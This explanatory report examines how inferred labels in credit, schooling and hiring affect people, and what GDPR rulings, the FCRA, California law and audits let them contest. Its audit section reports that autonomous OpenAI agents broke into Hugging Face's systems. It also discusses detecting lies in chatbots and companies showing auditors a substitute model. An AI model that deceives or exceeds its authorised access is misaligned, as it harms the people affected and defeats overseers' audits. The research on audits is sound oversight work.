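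The American flags were also older. That might matter less because a third of employers in the survey focused on the past six or seven years of credit history and another quarter looked further back. Dobbie and colleagues also examined people who had gone bankrupt four to six years earlier in states that banned employer credit checks, and found no effect on their employment. Most of these bans began around the financial crisis, which makes their effects hard to isolate, and other studies of them disagree. Dobbie and colleagues cite Clifford and Shoag, who found gains in neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, and Bartik and Nelson, who found that the bans made it harder for Black people to find jobs. Employers who can't check credit may rely more on other things, including their assumptions about race.

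Deleting a bankruptcy from a credit report does not delete the court's own record of it. Bos and colleagues point out that an American employer could still find that record in a background check. If many did, the American studies measured the effect of removing one copy of a judgement while another remained.

### A risk label in Wisconsin schools

A bankruptcy flag is a recorded fact that feeds into a score, whereas Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System produced something closer to an inferred attribute. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race, to predict whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. Schools received a list that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*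 (2023).

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, but 70% of those it rated high-risk did too.

The researchers measured the label's effect by comparing students on either side of the threshold between risk categories. Being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the margin of error ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the label may have helped or done nothing. Limiting the comparison to schools that actively used the system did not settle the question.

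One likely reason is that the label did not lead to any particular action. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, and about two-thirds of schools regularly logged in to see the predictions. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never prescribed how schools should respond to a score or systematically collected data on what they did.

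Some former students worried that the label itself could do harm. Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup (2023) that listing children this way meant "you're not even giving them a chance". The estimate makes a large drop in graduation unlikely for students near the threshold. It can't rule out that teachers expected less of these students or that the students felt singled out. It also compares a worse label with a milder one, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the schools had received no labels.

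Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed a prediction about each child. Students at the same school had fairly similar chances of graduating whatever their individual records showed, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculate that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have raised graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual predictions. The state would then have had no individual risk labels to store, although it might have stigmatised whole schools. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

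### From a recorded fact to an inferred attribute

None of these studies follows a label such as "unstable employment" from one company's file into another company's decision. The credit studies are a good guide to such labels only if later decision-makers see the label and act on it. Swedish employers could look up a default, and a bankruptcy automatically affected the scores American lenders used. But a label that a data broker sells to advertisers may never reach an employer, and, as in Wisconsin, even a label people see may change little.

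The label would also have to influence decisions about as much as a credit flag does. Bankruptcy predicts missed payments, so a lender has good reason to consider it, and deleting the flag hides useful information. A false inference gives the lender no such information. A lender that checked its labels might find that they predict nothing and stop using them, and the harm would then fade faster than in the credit studies. But if the lender refused everyone with the label, it would never see whether they would have repaid. This selective labels problem would hide the mistake, and the harm could last longer.

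People with a bankruptcy also know about it, so they can explain it in an interview or wait until the flag is removed before applying for a mortgage. The nurse can do neither if she has never seen her label, and the label may never expire.

The deletion would also have to last. A bankruptcy flag doesn't come back after the credit bureau removes it, but if a lender deleted the nurse's label and kept the same model and bank data, the next calculation would probably produce the label again. A study of deletion would then find little effect, even if the label was doing serious harm.

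An organisation could measure the effect directly by deleting old labels from a randomly chosen half of its files a year before the rest, then comparing what happened to the people in each half. It would have to stop the model from recreating the labels and tell any recipients to delete their copies. The Dutch tax office missed such an opportunity when it stopped using its fraud register for everyone in February 2020, which left no group whose entries were still in use for comparison.

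## What laws and court cases let people see and correct

People can ask an organisation to correct or delete a label only if they know it exists. Access laws and court files show how much they can find out in practice. This evidence is biased because people don't go to court over inferences they don't know about. It also mixes untested allegations with judgments that settle a point of law.

### Whether an inference is personal data

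The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Whether these rights cover inferences depends on what counts as personal data, and the EU's Court of Justice has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. The court was interpreting an older directive both times, but the GDPR largely kept that directive's definition of personal data.

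*YS* (2014) concerned people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. For each applicant, an official wrote a memo that listed facts such as name, birth date and nationality, then analysed whether the law entitled the applicant to a permit. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check their data and get errors corrected, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis the way they can check a birth date. A lender might try the same argument to withhold the label "unstable employment", calling it an analysis of the nurse's deposits.

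*Nowak* (2017) makes that argument much harder to defend. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. A label that lowers the nurse's credit score would almost certainly be personal data too.

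The right to correct data is narrower than the right to see it. A candidate can't use it to change wrong answers, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew that day, but could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. Similarly, the nurse could correct a label that the lender had calculated from somebody else's account. If the deposits were hers, whether she could correct the label would depend on what the lender says it means. If it means "paid at irregular intervals", it is true of her. If it means "without steady work", it is false, and her agencies' records could prove that. If it means "likely to lose her job", it is a prediction, and she has no document that could refute it.

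### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. A credit bureau could once argue that it made no such decisions, because it only calculated a score and the bank decided what to do with it.

*SCHUFA* (2023) largely ruled out that reply. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, what it held about her. The bureau told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have to explain the decision to her, and it didn't have the information that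 the bureau held.

The Court set no figure for "strongly". The SCHUFA score was easy to classify because the referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An inference made earlier in the pipeline is harder to classify. If "unstable employment" is one of 145 inputs and changes the outcome for 3 applicants in 100, calculating that label is probably not a decision in its own right, though calculating the final score may be.

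*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the company then has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun and Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

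An explanation of that kind is useful but can leave out what the model inferred. A lender could tell the nurse that she would have got the loan if her deposits had arrived monthly. The lender could work this out by changing the input and rerunning the model, without knowing or revealing that the model had treated her as someone with an unstable job.

If a company says that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. The authority or court may therefore see details of the model that the applicant never sees. A country can't rule out access in advance for all cases that involve a trade secret.

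Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, when the decision seriously affects someone. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a human made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

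The 2026 amendments have made it unclear when Article 86 takes effect. They postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a rejected applicant could argue that it already applies. A company could answer that the right depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which has no effect until the postponed dates.

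### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. People can sometimes see them but have little power to challenge them. Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but still affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

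1. why the source data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an inference afterwards. In the nurse's case, the lender would have to justify using bank deposits to judge employment, explain why employment stability should affect a loan, and publish its error rates. If half its "unstable" flags were false, as in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, it would have to disclose that. She could not learn the error rate from a counterfactual explanation or a copy of her file.

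One objection is that there is no agreed standard for an "acceptable" inference. Some think a lender may use anything that predicts default, while others would rule out shopping habits or the number of lending apps on a phone. Regulators could settle this sector by sector, as discrimination law already does for some characteristics, but until they did, companies would not know what they were allowed to infer. Companies can also object that they have a right to form opinions about their customers and to keep their methods secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that these interests matter but don't accept that they should always prevail.

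A reliability test also can't show whether a method is right about a particular person, because it measures how well the method works overall. A label that is right for 95% of the people who receive it would probably pass the test, and the other 5% would still have to challenge it afterwards. To succeed, they might have to give more personal data, such as contracts or medical records, to a company they already distrust.

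The proposal is also weakest for unnamed inferences. Nubank can't justify an inference hidden in its model's 1,024 numbers if it doesn't know the model has made it, and a duty that applies only to named inferences might encourage companies to stop naming them. Requiring companies to probe the representation for a fixed list of attributes would reduce that problem.

### How an American credit dispute works

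The United States has no general federal right of access to personal data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people rights against consumer reporting agencies, which assemble or evaluate information about people for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. An agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people the information in their files and its sources, and investigate anything they dispute.

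Someone who finds an error sends the agency a dispute. The agency passes it to whoever supplied the information and normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If it leaves the entry unchanged, the person can add a short statement to the file.

The rule on unverifiable information could help people challenge inferences, because no document confirms that someone has "unstable employment". An agency might have to delete such a label for lack of proof, but it could also answer that it had verified the label by checking the deposits and repeating its calculation.

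Even disputes over ordinary facts can be difficult. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a case in which a woman said her credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She alleged three agencies had failed to reinvestigate properly. The judge refused to dismiss the case, which means only that it can continue.

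Entries that are accurate but misleading are harder still to correct. One woman's credit report showed that she had handed her home to her mortgage lender in 2016 and completed a bankruptcy in 2018, but it also listed a mortgage balance of $145,952 and a final payment due in 2055. She argued that the combination was misleading. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her because she had not alleged a factual inaccuracy, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, accepted in *Carvalho v. Equifax* (2010) that an entry can be inaccurate if it is misleading enough to affect a lender's decision. The nurse's best argument would be that her file is misleading in this way, since every deposit on it is correct.

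A score can be inaccurate in another sense if the agency miscalculated it. A credit reporting agency agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that a coding error had altered certain scores and other credit attributes for about three weeks in 2022, and a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in August 2026 (Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026)). The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but there was a clear standard for checking them, the score that the same formula would have produced without the error. Checking a score against that standard can't show whether the formula assesses people accurately.

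The right to see a file also has a large gap, because agencies do not have to disclose credit scores or "any other risk scores or predictors". Separate rules, written for lending, let people obtain a credit score and require a lender that relied on one to disclose it after a refusal. Job applicants depend on a different rule, which requires an employer to give them a copy of a consumer report before rejecting them because of it.

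### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for large employers. In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its assessments are consumer reports. Their claim does not depend on showing bias, unlike the discrimination case against Workday reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

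Erin Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior jobs on PayPal's website, through a link containing Eightfold's name, and did not get an interview. She alleges that Eightfold scored her without the notice, consent and chance to dispute errors that the FCRA requires. She also alleges that nobody showed her the report, which would explain why she doesn't say what score she received or identify a false statement about herself.

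The complaint relies heavily on Eightfold's own publications, including an engineer's post about how the software works. According to this account, the software turns each application into a "Match Score" in three steps.

| Step | Alleged output | What an applicant could check |
|---|---|---|
| Language models read the profile and the job | Embeddings | Nothing without a probe |
| Other models calculate features | Overlap in skills, likely future job titles, similarity of past employers to this one, likelihood of joining | Whether the skills and job history are right |
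| A final model combines the features | A score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 | Whether the software followed its own method |

Most of the features in the middle row have names, but not all of those can be checked. Kistler could show that the software had missed one of her skills, but she could hardly prove that it had predicted the wrong future job title, because the prediction is about something that hasn't happened yet.

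The complaint also alleges that Eightfold infers applicants' personalities. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions the labels "team player" and "introvert". The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. California's privacy law defines inferences in almost the same words, which makes the policy weaker evidence. A company may have copied the list from the statute to protect itself legally, whether or not its software estimates anyone's intelligence.

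Eightfold denies the allegations and argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a later brief, it said it does not compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It also says that candidates can view and correct errors (HR Brew, 2026), but the allegation in the complaint is that they cannot.

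The argument about software has some official support. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission said that a company does not assemble or evaluate information merely by selling software that lets a buyer do so. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called that guidance "inapplicable to many of the kinds of technology used today" (Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users*, 2024). It thought a developer could count as a consumer reporting agency if it collected data about people to train an algorithm that scores workers. The Trump administration withdrew the bureau's guidance in 2025, leaving the court to interpret the statute itself.

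Whether Eightfold resembles a credit bureau may therefore depend largely on where its data come from. If its software only compares a résumé with a job description, it resembles a tool the employer operates. The complaint alleges that the software also adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and keeps applicants' data for use when they apply elsewhere. If that is true, a mistake in one profile could affect a person's applications to several employers, and the company would look much more like a credit bureau.

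No court had decided any of this by the end of August 2026. The case had moved to a federal court in California, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August but had not yet ruled, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. A ruling for the applicants at this stage would let the case go ahead but would not establish that their account is true. If they won the case, applicants could receive a copy of the report before a rejection, but Eightfold might still argue that the Match Score is a "predictor" and so exempt from the general right to see a file.

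### California's rule on inferences

California's privacy law is clearer than the GDPR about inferences. Its definition of personal information expressly includes those that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. People can ask a business for this information and, since 2023, ask it to correct inaccuracies. Job applicants have the same rights.

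In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that the right covers inferences a business generated itself, including those drawn from public records, but that the business need not reveal the algorithm that produced them. The opinion carries weight but does not bind courts. If the nurse lived in California, this interpretation would let her ask a company covered by the law whether it had labelled her employment unstable.

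The privacy law exempts activities that the FCRA regulates. If Kistler wins, Eightfold could argue that applicants must use the federal dispute process instead of the state's right to know. If she loses because Eightfold is not a consumer reporting agency, the exemption would not apply. More California rules take effect in January 2027. According to Epstein Becker Green, they will require more disclosure, and in many cases a right to opt out, when automated technology replaces human decisions about employment.

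### What an official audit measures

New York City takes a different approach with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary. The main measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50% of men and 45% of women do, the ratio for women is 0.9. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to check whether the scores are right. A tool that scored everyone at random would still get good results, with ratios close to 1.

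The ratios can hide unequal treatment too. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that Stanford researchers found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Pooling results across positions can hide this discrimination, as the pymetrics records showed.

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched for disclosures by 391 employers and found only 18 published audits, which left applicants with little to consult. The figure doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because some of those without a published audit may not have used such a tool.

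### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access may miss failures and will struggle to explain the ones they find. White-box access lets them search for failures more efficiently, run probes and edit the model's internal state. The paper also argues for outside-the-box access, which includes the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, a company could let auditors work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

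In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that whether the extra access is worth it depends on the question. Across three tasks, they varied which parts of the model the auditor could see, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network the auditor trained to analyse the results.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger analysis network |
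| Detect when a developer reports the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | 4 large language models | Access to one hidden layer, then modest gains from the other resources |

The result for group gaps is largely expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. New York's auditors could therefore do their current job better with more data, and white-box access would add little. But Goyal and colleagues did not test whether an auditor can find a false inference about a person or show that it changed a decision. The experiments on résumé screening suggest that white-box access matters more for those tasks, since editing a race direction showed something that comparing outputs could not.

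The result on manipulation matters for any audit that relies on the company's cooperation. A lender could show an auditor doctored answers from a fair-looking model while using another model on its customers. Early layers may make a substitution easier to spot because they preserve much of the original input. The classifiers were small and the researchers controlled the whole experiment, so a determined company might be harder to catch.

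In practice, the company being investigated often sets the terms of the investigation. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

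### Which routes reach the numbers inside a model

A latent representation of an identified customer probably counts as personal data under *Nowak*, because it concerns that person and affects how the bank treats them. The nurse could therefore ask a European bank for her 1,024 numbers, though no judgment described here has tested such a request. The numbers alone would not help her much, because she would need a probe to find out what they encode, and the bank could not simply give her the other customers' data needed to train one.

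The FCRA defines a person's file as everything an agency has recorded and kept about them, however the agency stores it. That could include an embedding, but the agency could reply that an embedding is a predictor and therefore exempt. California's rule fits a label such as "unstable employment" much better than a list of numbers that nobody has interpreted.

| Route | Named score or label | Latent representation |
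|---|---|---|
| EU right of access | Usually | Arguably, but unreadable alone |
| EU right to an explanation | Often, through its effect on the result | No |
| FCRA file and dispute | Yes, with an exception for scores and predictors | Arguably, but untested |
| California's right to know | Yes | Doubtful |
| New York City's hiring audit | Only as group ratios | No |
| Inspection by a regulator or under a court order | Yes | Yes, if the order or legal power extends to the model |
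| White-box audit by agreement | Yes | Yes |

Requests by individuals work best for records in plain language. ChatGPT users who donated their data obtained readable memories through such requests, but no activations. European data protection authorities can obtain more, because they can demand the data and equipment they need for an investigation. The Dutch authority used this power to copy the whole FSV register. An authority could also use it to obtain a bank's stored representations for all its customers, which would be enough to train a probe. To establish whether an encoded attribute changed the nurse's result, the authority would also need the version of the model that scored her, which the bank may have replaced by the time she complains.
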